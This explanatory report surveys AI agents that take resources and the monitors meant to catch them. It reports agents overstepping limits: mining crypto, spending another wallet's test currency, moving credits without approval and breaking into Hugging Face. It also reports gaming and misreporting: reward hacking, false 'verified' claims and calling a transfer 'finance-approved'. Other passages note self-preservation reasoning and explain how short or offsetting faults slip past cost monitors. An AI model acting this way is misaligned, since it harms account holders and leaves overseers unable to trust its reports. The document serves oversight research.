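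The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The account of the incident includes no transcripts of the agent's reasoning, no amounts of money or GPU time, and no count of the episodes. The developers don't report where any proceeds went or whether the agent tried to spend them. Mining also fits the instrumental argument poorly here, because the developers say the tasks did not require it and describe no way for the agent to use the proceeds. If an agent started mining and then did nothing more with it, that would be dangerous, but it would not be evidence of a plan to acquire resources.

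The alerts matched the agent's tool calls, so an independent intruder is unlikely. Hostile text or code in one of the task repositories could still have led the agent to make those calls. The developers later created attacks of this kind to train ROME to resist them, but in their account of the incident they don't discuss whether one had caused it.

### An agent that spent someone else's test currency

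OpenAI's account of a second incident gives more detail about the agent's reasoning. On 26 June 2026, during internal training, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the assignment included putting working smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose currency has no market value. Publishing a contract there still requires a fee in that currency.

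Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had supplied no funded wallet and given no permission to spend from an account the model found by itself. After trying and failing to get free test currency, the agent wrote a script that checked 362 addresses whose keys anyone could derive from widely known recovery phrases, found one with enough money and used it to pay the fee. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the agent considered in its reasoning whether it had permission, and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the currency had no real-world value.

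The agent reported that the work was complete but left out where the money had come from. Engadget says the agent hid what it had done, which goes further than the quoted evidence. OpenAI states that the agent "did not disclose" the spending, and this omission could have been deliberate or careless.

The agent took the money to do the job it had been given, with no evident second goal. It did so after running short, which is when resources should matter according to the instrumental argument. The misalignment was in how it got the money. OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its own judgement about harm for the account holder's permission.

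OpenAI's own costs would probably have revealed little about the theft. The fee came out of another person's wallet, and one script can check hundreds of addresses in a few steps. The run might have cost less than an honest one in which the agent kept looking for free currency until it reached a limit. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* notes that OpenAI redacted the amount spent, so outsiders can't compare it with the cost of the run.

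OpenAI found the incident three months later, on 25 September, after expanding its internal monitoring that month. The monitoring now covers all traffic and alerts security staff if a model gets live internet access. As with ROME, the safeguard is based on what the agent connects to rather than how many resources it uses.

An agent can also gain computing power that its own token count doesn't include. In September 2026, OpenAI published six other reports of unexpected behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes how models in training used an internal software store to pass messages between separate runs, and how agents improved their answers with notes left by other agents. OpenAI thinks this can raise the effective computing power available to an agent. An agent that benefited from such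 notes could look unusually efficient, because its token count would omit the work other runs had done for it.

OpenAI also warned that the six reports describe individual cases and do not measure how often its models behave this way. The same is true of the wallet case. To find out when agents take resources, researchers have to give them the opportunity many times under controlled conditions.

### Giving agents a chance to take resources

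Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did this with seven tasks in a simulated workplace. Each had an official procedure and a shortcut that the company's policy normally forbade. Three of the tasks were about resources:

- In the budget task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its team was short of credits. The agent could reduce usage and request more, or move credits from another team without approval from the finance department.
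- In the quota task, the agent had to submit a GPU job before a deadline. It could request priority, or use an account with higher privileges that nobody had assigned to it.
- In the ledger task, the agent had to validate a report on the company's tokens. It could reconcile the accounts, or transfer tokens into a restricted reserve to make the audit pass.

In the other four tasks, the agent could interfere with maintenance or shutdown controls, or leave hidden notes for later sessions. The researchers ran each of ten models three times on every task under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. Software checked the final state of the files and services to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own explanation.

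Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The rate was 17.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was at most 6.5 percent for each of the other eight models, including zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The conditions made a large difference to the rate. The paper gives counts for the first and last rows of the table below, and the other counts were calculated from the published differences and the total.

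| Condition | Is the shortcut allowed? | Can the official procedure succeed? | Runs with the shortcut, of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Yes | 4 |
| The agent is monitored | No | Yes | 6 |
| The policy is vague | Unclear | Yes | 14 |
| The stakes are critical | No | Yes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | No | Yes | 3 |
| The shortcut is allowed and useful | Yes | Yes | 17 |
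| The shortcut is allowed but useless | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The official procedure is blocked | No | No | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1 percent includes 18 runs in which the agent had permission to take the shortcut. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2.0 percent) when the policy clearly forbade it and the official procedure could succeed. The rate rose to 17.6 percent when the official procedure was blocked.

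This pattern supports the narrower version of the instrumental argument. Agents broke the rule mainly when they could not succeed otherwise, and they almost never used a permitted shortcut that didn't help. Telling them the task was critical had no effect. The result doesn't show that agents seek resources in general. The budget task was one of three that produced 73 of the 86 cases, but the other two concerned maintenance and shutdown. The quota and ledger tasks together produced at most 11 cases in 480 runs, so a chance to acquire resources was not enough by itself.

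The records of individual runs suggest that most of these agents were working on their assigned task. The researchers reviewed all 86 cases with the help of a model and confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that stated the limit. In one blocked budget run, GLM-5.1 reduced usage safely, found that it was still 500 credits short and took those credits from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against the user.

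Some agents then misdescribed what they had done, as when Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". An overseer who relied on the final message would have seen nothing wrong, and checking the budget would not have helped, because the transfer had removed the shortfall. In all three resource tasks, the shortcut makes the agent's own accounts look normal by moving the cost or the discrepancy elsewhere. To detect this, a monitor would have to check who owned the credits or the account.

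In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. The count fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy, and also to 4 of 18 when they gave the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. The tasks were short and had no live users, so the rates may not carry over to real workplaces.

### Does reinforcement learning make agents seek resources?

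ROME's developers connect its behaviour to reinforcement learning. If rewards for success teach models that resources and freedom from interruption are useful, such behaviour should become more common as training continues. Alparslan and colleagues tested part of this idea on 16 released versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, each from a different point in its training. They gave every version the same 76 written scenarios from the InstrumentalEval test. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer contained reasoning about matters such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

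The share of such answers was 25.0 percent after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2 percent after further training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1 percent after 200 steps of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, then fell to 11.8 percent in the final version, which was lower than before reinforcement learning began.

The evidence is stronger for the fall than for the rise. Between the first and last versions, 13 scenarios changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. The paper gives different *p*-values for the same test in the abstract and the main text (0.015 and 0.009), but both point to a real decline. At the peak, GPT-4o and a second judge agreed on only 55 percent of the answers, close to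 the 50 percent expected if each had guessed at random between two options, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

The researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens for every answer may also be a problem, because a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it reaches a conclusion. If later versions reasoned for longer, the judge might have seen fewer finished answers from them.

This experiment is compatible with the ROME incident, because OLMo-3 wrote about what it would do, while ROME ran commands on real servers. InstrumentalEval also has no category for acquiring money or computing power, although hacking into computers comes close. The results are evidence against a general claim that reinforcement learning makes models steadily more inclined to seek power, but they don't show whether an agent trained with tools will learn to take resources when its environment lets it.

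### Are longer runs more misaligned?

Long runs can contain more misbehaviour even if the agent is no worse at any particular step. OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour in limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, and its earlier evaluations had not caught it. The company explains that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each step carries a probability *p* of such an action, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is

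1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 0.1 percent chance of an incident, the chance of at least one is 2 percent in a 20-step run and 26 percent in a 300-step run. An overseer who read only the longest runs would find more incidents per run but no more per step read. Longer runs would have more incidents because they gave the agent more opportunities, so their length would not be a symptom of a bad goal.

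Hard tasks can also cause both long runs and misbehaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test whose creators suspected that a few of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's agents reached the same conclusion, which appears to have motivated them to cheat. They broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also spent much more time discussing the very hard tasks with one another. The difficulty of the tasks may have caused both the high resource use and the misconduct. Similarly, agents in the workplace experiment took more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked.

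*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning made models' answers worse. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted distraction but relied too much on a problem's resemblance to familiar ones. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in its own preservation. This result comes closest to showing a coherent unwanted goal, but it is based on the model's written answers to questions, not its use of tools.

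*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difference between a wrong goal and confusion directly. The researchers ran models repeatedly on the same problems and divided their errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. For squared errors, the measure is

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For example, suppose two agents should each spend $100. One always spends $120, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The other spends $80 or $120 with equal probability, so its average is correct and its incoherence is 1. Both are $20 off every time, but only the first behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong target, and a single bill of $120 could have come from either agent.

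The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The longer they reasoned and acted, the more incoherent their failures became. This suggests that inconsistency is likely to account for more of the error in long failed runs than in short ones. This share may differ in current agents, because the models tested are older than those in the workplace experiment and in OpenAI's incidents.

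Systematic error can grow even when incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, also rises. For example, if bias² rises from 4 to 9 and variance rises from 1 to 27, incoherence rises from 20 to 75 percent. A consistent error doesn't prove that an agent has a hidden goal, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction will also make the same mistake every time.

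## Can misbehaviour make a run shorter and cheaper?

Some misbehaviour saves work. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task, and a loophole is most attractive when it takes less effort than the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cite a coding agent that found the fix it was supposed to work out by looking at the project's later commits. An agent that copies a fix can skip most of the debugging, and the patch will still pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can show that a patch works but not that the agent produced it by legitimate means. An overseer who looked only for long and expensive runs would miss this kind of cheating.

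### Measuring how early the reward is available

Wang and colleagues developed a test for such shortcuts called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs before it can get the reward. TRACE doesn't count tokens, because a model that already has the answer can still write a long and plausible justification.

The researchers take a finished response, cut its reasoning at a certain percentage, and insert the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so the model has to answer at once. For a maths problem, they sample five answers at each cut and record the share that the scorer accepts. For a programming problem, they sample one program and record the share of tests it passes, or full marks if it triggers a loophole in the scoring. Repeating this at successive cuts gives a curve of expected reward against the share of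 reasoning used. The TRACE score is the area under that curve:

TRACE score = ∫₀¹ *R*(*x*) d*x*

Here *R*(*x*) is the expected reward when the model sees only the first fraction *x* of its reasoning. (This is a different curve from the one behind AUROC.)

Suppose two models each write 1,000 tokens about the same maths problem, so counting tokens would show no difference between them. The first works the answer out, and its forced answers are wrong until it has 80 percent of its reasoning. Its curve is at 0 for the first 80 percent and at 1 for the rest, so it scores 0.2. The second copies the answer from a hint in the prompt, and its forced answers pass once it has 10 percent of its reasoning, so it scores 0.9.

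Wang and colleagues use the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the threshold for suspicious scores. They assume that the model has not yet learned to cheat by then.

### Results against monitors that read the reasoning

The researchers planted four loopholes and trained small models to exploit them, including versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scoring |
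|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | The correct answer appears as the problem's ID number | Any negative number passes |
| Programming problems | The prompt contains a solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the word `else` passes |

They labelled a response as hacked if it earned the reward only because of the loophole. To test this, they replaced the hint with a wrong one or graded the response with a sound scorer.

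The baselines were larger models that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating: Qwen2.5-72B for maths and Qwen2.5-32B for programming. Wang and colleagues report that TRACE improved on these monitors' F1 scores by more than 65 percent in maths and more than 30 percent in programming. In a harder test, all the responses came from a single model with 3 billion parameters, which was given the hint on some problems but not others. TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, the monitor scored less than 0.1 and TRACE scored 0.6, which means TRACE still made many errors.

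The negative-number loophole shows why reading a model's reasoning can fail to catch misbehaviour. Some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer, so the monitor had almost nothing suspicious to read. But when the researchers made the models answer before they had finished reasoning, the answers were already negative.

Reasoning length did not reveal the cheating either, because it changed in similar ways during training whether or not a model cheated. The exception was the smallest model, which learned to exploit the `else` loophole without writing any reasoning. TRACE can't score a response with no reasoning, but a token count would have shown the change.

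Wang and colleagues also tried to use the scores to discover loopholes. They sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. The model identified the answers disguised as problem IDs, but the prompt had already told it that hacked cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment shows that the scores separated hacked responses from honest ones, but not that the method would find a loophole nobody suspected.

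### When early reward misleads

TRACE depends on the loophole being easier than the task. To make cheating harder, Wang and colleagues replaced a direct hint with a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to exploit the hint but still ended up with close to the maximum reward. The 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch this kind of cheating because the model had to write out the calculation. TRACE and the monitor may therefore complement each other, though the researchers don't report TRACE scores for these harder hints.

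Honest answers to easy questions can also look like cheating. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models wrote 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. If such an answer is correct and the model sticks to it, an honest response would score roughly 0.4 to 0.5. In a more extreme example from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a model's internal activations showed high confidence in its final answer from the first step, although the model wrote that it needed to recall the term in question. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold.

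TRACE also takes more work than checking what a run cost. Cutting one maths response at ten points would require 50 extra answers, and the overseer needs the full reasoning, the ability to restart the model partway through it, and access to the scorer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) removes the need for a scorer by measuring how early the model settles on its own final answer. The paper treats early commitment as grounds for suspicion rather than proof of cheating, and leaves for future work a direct comparison with TRACE on models trained to cheat.

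### Shortcuts inside long agent runs

Wang and colleagues tested the method on single responses, and it would be harder to apply to agents that use tools. To cut a run at step 20, an overseer would have to restore every file and database to its state at that step, then make the agent submit its work. The score would also be harder to interpret, because an honest agent's half-finished program may already pass some tests, so steady progress would raise the score just as cheating would.

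Agents don't necessarily cheat at the start of a run, which limits how much work cheating can save. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, and the agents usually exploited the loophole partway through, after doing legitimate work. The cheating can also be brief. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 runs in which research agents hacked their reward. The median run had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the hack. This is partly because the researchers inserted the hacks into 128 of the runs. Still, a run can contain serious cheating and have an ordinary length.

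Other evidence can reveal hacking when length does not. *hacktrace* (2026), which describes a different detector with a similar name, compares coding runs on the same problem that ended at the same turn. The best version of its detector still had an AUROC of 0.998 on the paper's test set.

### Stopping early and reporting success

An agent can also use few resources because it does too little. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task on which Qwen3.7-Max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, then said it was ready for the next instruction. It scored zero. A monitor that only checks for resource use above a limit would not have flagged this run. The agent used no loophole, and the run shows no sign of a goal other than the user's.

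Agents on long tasks run out of time more often than they stop early. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 tasks that took an average of 239 steps and 89 minutes. They classified how 660 unsuccessful runs ended, although their totals elsewhere imply 732 such runs. The agent was still working when time ran out in 518 of the 660 runs, and it stopped by itself in 124. Fourteen of those 124 runs had earned at least three-quarters of the available credit, and the researchers call these false finishes. Seven of the 14 were different models stopping on the same legal task, so the count reflects that task as much as it reflects agents in general.

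Failed runs usually use more resources than successful ones, but they can use less when they fail early. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of models and harnesses on three sets of tasks. Solved tasks took more model calls than failed ones in 18 of 20 combinations on TUA-Bench, a test of general terminal use, and in 17 of 20 on the harder Terminal-Bench 4, but in only 1 of 21 on ALE-CLI, a test of professional work. Some of the short failures were due to the harness. The OpenHands harness ended 55 runs because the agent kept repeating the same failing action, and 34 runs in the PI harness hung on a command that never returned.

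Agents also ended failed runs by reporting success. The researchers inspected all 45 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 that Kimi K3 failed in a harness called openJiuwen. Thirty-five of these runs ended with a final report, and in every report the agent claimed to have verified all the requirements. The agents couldn't see the grader's criteria, so they had to devise their own checks.

In one run, the agent had to build a game console whose video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. It fixed real errors at first, then made the remaining mismatch disappear by comparing frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the console's output. When the harness prompted it to check again, it used the same faulty comparison for seven more turns. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In a different harness, the same AI model took longer, fixed the defect and passed. The failed run included checks,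 so a monitor that counted verification steps would have found nothing missing.

A false report can come from a malfunction or from misalignment. An agent that trusts a faulty check has made a mistake, while one that knowingly claims a check it never ran is deceiving the user. In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its own work, such as a defect in its test, and stopped. That could be poor judgement or a convenient excuse, and the length of the run doesn't help to show which.

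Measuring false reports also requires knowing which agents made a report. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, three agents wrongly claimed success in 15.0, 34.2 and 26.8 percent of their failed attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those 70 ended because it reached a limit. A low number of false claims from Claude Sonnet 5 would therefore be weak evidence of honesty.

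### Ruling out stalling

An agent can appear safer by doing less. If a test penalises harmful actions, an agent that takes no action will score well on safety, so researchers need to check that a safety gain doesn't come from inaction.

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) used path length and redundancy for this purpose. In a simplified model of New York City, 150 "blue" agents tried to reach destinations while 100 "red" agents tried to talk them into passing billboards. The researchers repeatedly retrained both groups on the results of earlier rounds. With the original model, 76.0 percent of blue agents visited a billboard, compared with 70.7 percent in the safest later generation.

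For each blue agent, redundancy is

redundancy = *T* / max(1, *U*)

where *T* is the number of steps and *U* is the number of different places visited. An agent that stood still or circled would have a high redundancy, and one that gave up early would have a short path. The table compares the original model with the safest generation.

| | Original model | Safest generation |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 9.12 | 9.38 |
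| Average redundancy | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| Reached the destination and avoided billboards | 26 | 36 |
| Did not reach the destination but avoided billboards | 10 | 8 |

Path length and redundancy barely changed, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that the agents did not become safer by stalling. The last two rows are more direct evidence for this, because stalling should have increased the number of agents that avoided billboards without arriving, and that number fell slightly. The safety gain is less certain. A difference of eight agents out of 150 could easily occur by chance, especially since it comes from the best of nine later generations.

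### A range instead of a ceiling

A monitor needs an expected range for the task, with an alarm on each side. If *m* is the median cost of healthy runs on a task and *c* is the cost of the current run, a simple rule is to flag the run when

*c* < *m*/2 or *c* > 2*m*

By the earlier lognormal estimate, the upper alarm would flag about 200 runs a day at a company with 10,000 ordinary runs a day. The lower alarm would roughly double that number, but it could catch the research agent that stopped after four turns.

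The lower limit would still miss many shortcuts. An agent that does 60 percent of the usual work before it finds a loophole, then finishes almost immediately, costs about 0.6*m* and stays within the range. An agent that inserts a single dishonest command into an otherwise normal run also stays within it. Two opposite faults can also offset each other, for example when an agent skips the tests and then repeats a failed command until the total cost looks normal. Separate ranges for different kinds of steps, such as edits and test runs, would make these offsetting faults easier to notice.

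The range must also fit the harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra made 2,560 model calls on Terminal-Bench 4 with PI and scored 60.3 percent. With DeepSeek Harness, it made 11,879 calls and scored 52.4 percent. A lower limit based on DeepSeek Harness would flag most of the PI runs, even though PI was cheaper and scored higher.

Comparing a run with others on the same task may also help an overseer who reads the record. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 detected 63 percent of reward hacks when it could compare runs and 45 percent when it judged each run alone.

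After a high reading, the overseer can look for loops, blocked resources and work nobody requested, but after a low one, they should check whether the work exists and how the agent produced it. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a harness that automates part of this second check by treating an agent's claim to be finished as a proposal it can reject. On a task that required 21 cities in a spreadsheet, the harness rejected the claim when only eight were present and kept the run open until the agent filled in the rest. This check catches missing cells, but it would accept 21 correct cities copied from a leaked answer sheet.

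## How well do monitors of steps, tokens and cost work?

Monitors of resource use can catch agents that loop or struggle for a long time, but they miss many short failures and raise false alarms on a noticeable share of healthy runs. No one appears to have published a test of such a monitor on runs labelled as misaligned, so it is unknown how well these monitors detect misalignment.

The simplest monitors stop a run when it reaches a fixed limit. Others look for repetition, compare the run with earlier ones, or learn what normal behaviour looks like from healthy runs.

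### Fixed caps on steps and money

A step cap ends a run after a set number of turns, whatever the agent is doing. Common toolkits for building agents, such as LangChain, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, have one built in, but developers can leave it out or put it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. Their software flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one project, the program kept calling the model as long as each reply included another web search request. Its break command ended only a smaller loop inside the main one. The scan can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons the code doesn't show, so 68 is not an estimate of how often agents fail to stop.

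Caps on steps and caps on spending overlap a good deal. In the coding runs that *TurnCost* (2026) analyses, the number of turns accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the size of tool results for only 4 percent. The coding benchmark *CodeClash* (2025) allows 30 turns and $1 per round. Its agents almost never reached the spending limit, but some models often ran out of turns. However, a step cap doesn't guarantee a maximum bill, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out, and a cap on each request doesn't limit the number of requests.

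A circuit breaker cuts off further calls once a run crosses a limit. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which is about attacks that run up an agent's bill, combines several limits in three presets. The table lists some of these limits.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth of the prompt in one turn, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
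| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Even the relaxed preset would stop a lot of ordinary work. In Nashid and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's successful repairs cost $1.88 on average, and the desktop tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* took one agent about 318 tool calls each. The cost limit also takes effect only after a call has crossed it, so one very expensive call can overshoot it.

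A limit that is too low mostly stops healthy runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) first used a limit of 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs by Kimi K3. When the researchers repeated those runs with a limit of 120, 108 succeeded. Kimi K3 solved each of the five tasks at least 86 percent of the time, so a limit on harder tasks would catch more real failures.

A cap's location also affects how well it works. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 budget overruns, notes that other code can bypass a limit in the developer's own program. A limit at the provider is harder to bypass because the provider can refuse further service. This difference would matter most for a misaligned agent that could edit the harness containing its cap.

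### Loop rules

Loop rules check for repetition, so a long run of varied work doesn't trigger them. The exact-match rules described earlier need little compute but miss repetition with small variations. DeepEval's text check allows some variation by flagging consecutive outputs that are at least 85 percent similar, but it can miss sentences that say the same thing in different words. Loop rules also flag healthy runs, because successful agents repeat themselves too, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the cloud-fault study.

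Repetition can be a better sign that an agent has finished than that it has failed. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded coding runs and scored the agent's patch at intermediate points with tests that the agent never saw. With the mini-SWE-agent harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and these commands accounted for 42 percent of the cost of those runs. In 80 to 87 percent of those runs, it submitted the same patch it had when its tests first passed.

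Researchers tested a rule that stops a run when the same patch has passed the agent's tests twice. In 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23 percent, and success fell by 1.0 point. The uncertainty was too large to rule out a drop of more than 2 points, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

The same rule did more harm in another harness, SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues explain why by splitting the change in success into three factors:

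change in success = −*r* · *u* · *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch later, and *δ* is the net number of repairs per changed patch. The two harnesses had similar *δ*, at 0.07 and 0.08. But *u* was 10 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 40 percent in SWE-agent, where the rule lowered success by 2.8 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised success by 0.9 points. A developer can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary runs and needs hidden tests only for *δ*.

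### Comparison with earlier runs

A limit can also be based on the agent's earlier runs. *More with Less* capped the number of turns at the 75th percentile of earlier runs. Costs on SWE-bench fell by 24 to 68 percent for three models, with little effect on the share of tasks solved. The agents received reminders of the limit, so some may have finished sooner instead of being cut off.

*EET* (2026) uses experience from past runs to decide when to end the current one. With GPT-5-mini, it lowered the costs of three coding agents by 19 to 55 percent, and none of them solved fewer tasks. This shows that ending runs early can save money, but not that those runs contained a fault.

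To detect faults, it is better to compare a run with earlier runs of the same task. Suppose costs vary as in the earlier lognormal estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.34 in the logarithm. An alarm at 1.75 times the median cost then flags 5 percent of healthy runs. If a fault doubles a run's cost, the alarm catches about 65 percent of affected runs. It catches about a third if the fault adds 50 percent to the cost, and 9 percent if the fault adds 10 percent.

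These detection rates apply only to faults that raise the cost. Bai and colleagues' repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that many failures don't. These upper limits also miss agents that stop too early.

### Training a monitor on healthy runs

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors that need no examples of failure. The study covers 2,823 runs with three agent frameworks, three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 1,002 of the analysed runs, the failure came from a fault injected partway through, such as a corrupted document or a series of tool errors.

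At each step, the basic version of the monitor receives 43 numbers. Thirty-two are a fingerprint of the text, four describe how uncertain the model was about its words, and the rest record facts such as the tool used, the delay, the output length and any error. The monitor therefore uses more than step and token counts, but the whole process takes less than a millisecond per step and needs no second language model.

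The main monitor is an echo-state network, a neural network whose internal connections are random and never change. The network combines each step's numbers with fading traces of earlier steps. Training adjusts only the last layer, which uses this combination to predict the next step's numbers. All the training runs are healthy, so the network learns how a healthy run usually continues. A large prediction error means that the current run has become unusual.

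#### The CUSUM alarm

One surprising step is weak evidence, because healthy runs have them too. The monitor therefore adds up the surprises with CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a test that E. S. Page published in 1954:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *κ*), with *S*₀ = 0

Here *z*ₜ is the prediction error at step *t*, scaled so that 0 is typical of a healthy run. Subtracting the allowance *κ* at every step keeps small errors from accumulating. The total *S*ₜ can't fall below 0, so a long healthy stretch can't hide a later problem. The monitor raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *θ*.

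In this invented example, *κ* is 0.5, *θ* is 3.5, and something goes wrong at step 4.

| Step | Surprise *z* | Total *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 4.0 (alarm) |

None of these steps would stand out by itself. If healthy surprises follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of healthy steps reach 1.5. Four such steps in a row are much less likely, and the alarm sounds at the fourth. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) describes the same trade-off in engines, where CUSUM catches small faults without raising more false alarms but takes longer.

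Dubey keeps separate totals for the text, the uncertainty and the other measurements, and compares the highest with a threshold. For a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the level that the highest total exceeds in 5 percent of a second set of healthy runs.

#### How many failures the monitor caught

In a test on simulated telemetry, the monitor caught 71 percent of failures at a false-alarm budget of 5 percent, with an AUROC of 0.872. A program generated the telemetry without running a language model and built in the pattern that each fault would leave. The abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* on Hugging Face attributes the detection results to the 2,823 runs, but in the full text they come from this separate test. Dubey warns that the paper bases no claim about deployment on it.

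Results on live runs were worse. In a direct comparison with other checks, the monitor caught 54 percent of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17 percent. Across nine sets of live runs, it caught 48 to 100 percent of loops but at most 20 percent of cases in which the agent received the wrong document.

Failures that nobody injected were even harder to detect. Of 30 runs at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, 11 failed. Seven of these ended silently without an answer, and the monitor's telemetry showed no sign of them, though a five-line program that checked for a missing answer caught all seven. The monitor caught only one of three invented figures, and overall its ranking separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance.

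Simple checks of the agent's work did better in the direct comparison too. One recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96 percent of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Dubey had written them after looking at failures from the same experiment, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93 percent of failures, with no false alarms among 64 healthy runs. These checks suit tasks whose answers software can recompute, but many agent tasks don't have such answers.

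The monitor also needs new healthy runs whenever the set-up changes. After training on runs by one model, Qwen2.5, it flagged 75 percent of healthy runs by another, Llama 3.1, with an AUROC of 0.527. Training on Llama's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A company that often changes its model or harness would have to keep collecting runs it knows are healthy.

#### Why short failures escape

In the invented example, a run that ended at step 6 would have reached a total of only 3.0 and raised no alarm. If the surprise stays at *z*, the total takes about *θ*/(*z* − *κ*) steps to reach the threshold. A mild fault therefore takes longer to detect than a severe one, and some runs end before the alarm is raised.

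A monitor can have a good AUROC and still be nearly useless as an alarm, because AUROC averages over all thresholds while an overseer has to choose one. Dubey found this on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another research group. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, so it ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, but it caught only 4.8 percent of the 771 failures at the 5 percent budget. In 61 percent of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the first sign of trouble. Of the 53 failed runs that continued for at least nine steps, the monitor caught 51 percent.

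### Warnings and the tokens that follow them

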